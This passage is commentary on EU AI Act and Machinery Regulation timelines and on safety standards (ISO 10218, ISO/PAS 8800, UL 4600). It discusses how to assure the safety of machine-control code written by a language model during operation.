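Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules in the meantime. That concern is fair, but the same amendment delays the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products until 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission's requirements are late or weaker. The Machinery Regulation's general rule on logic errors applies from January 2027 regardless.

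Three technical standards cover neighbouring areas:

| Standard | What it covers | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots, and the workplaces that use them | Requirements for safety functions, stopping, and people working near robots |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring for those components, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
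| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles | A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use |

Neither the three standards nor the Machinery Regulation appears to set out a procedure for control code that a language model writes while the machine is in service. Their general requirements still apply to the systems they cover, but do not specify how much testing a program needs when it has just been written and will run only once. UL 4600's safety case comes closest to a workable method because the developer can base the argument on everything the permission scope allows. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the machine safe with any program within that scope, including those the model has not yet written.
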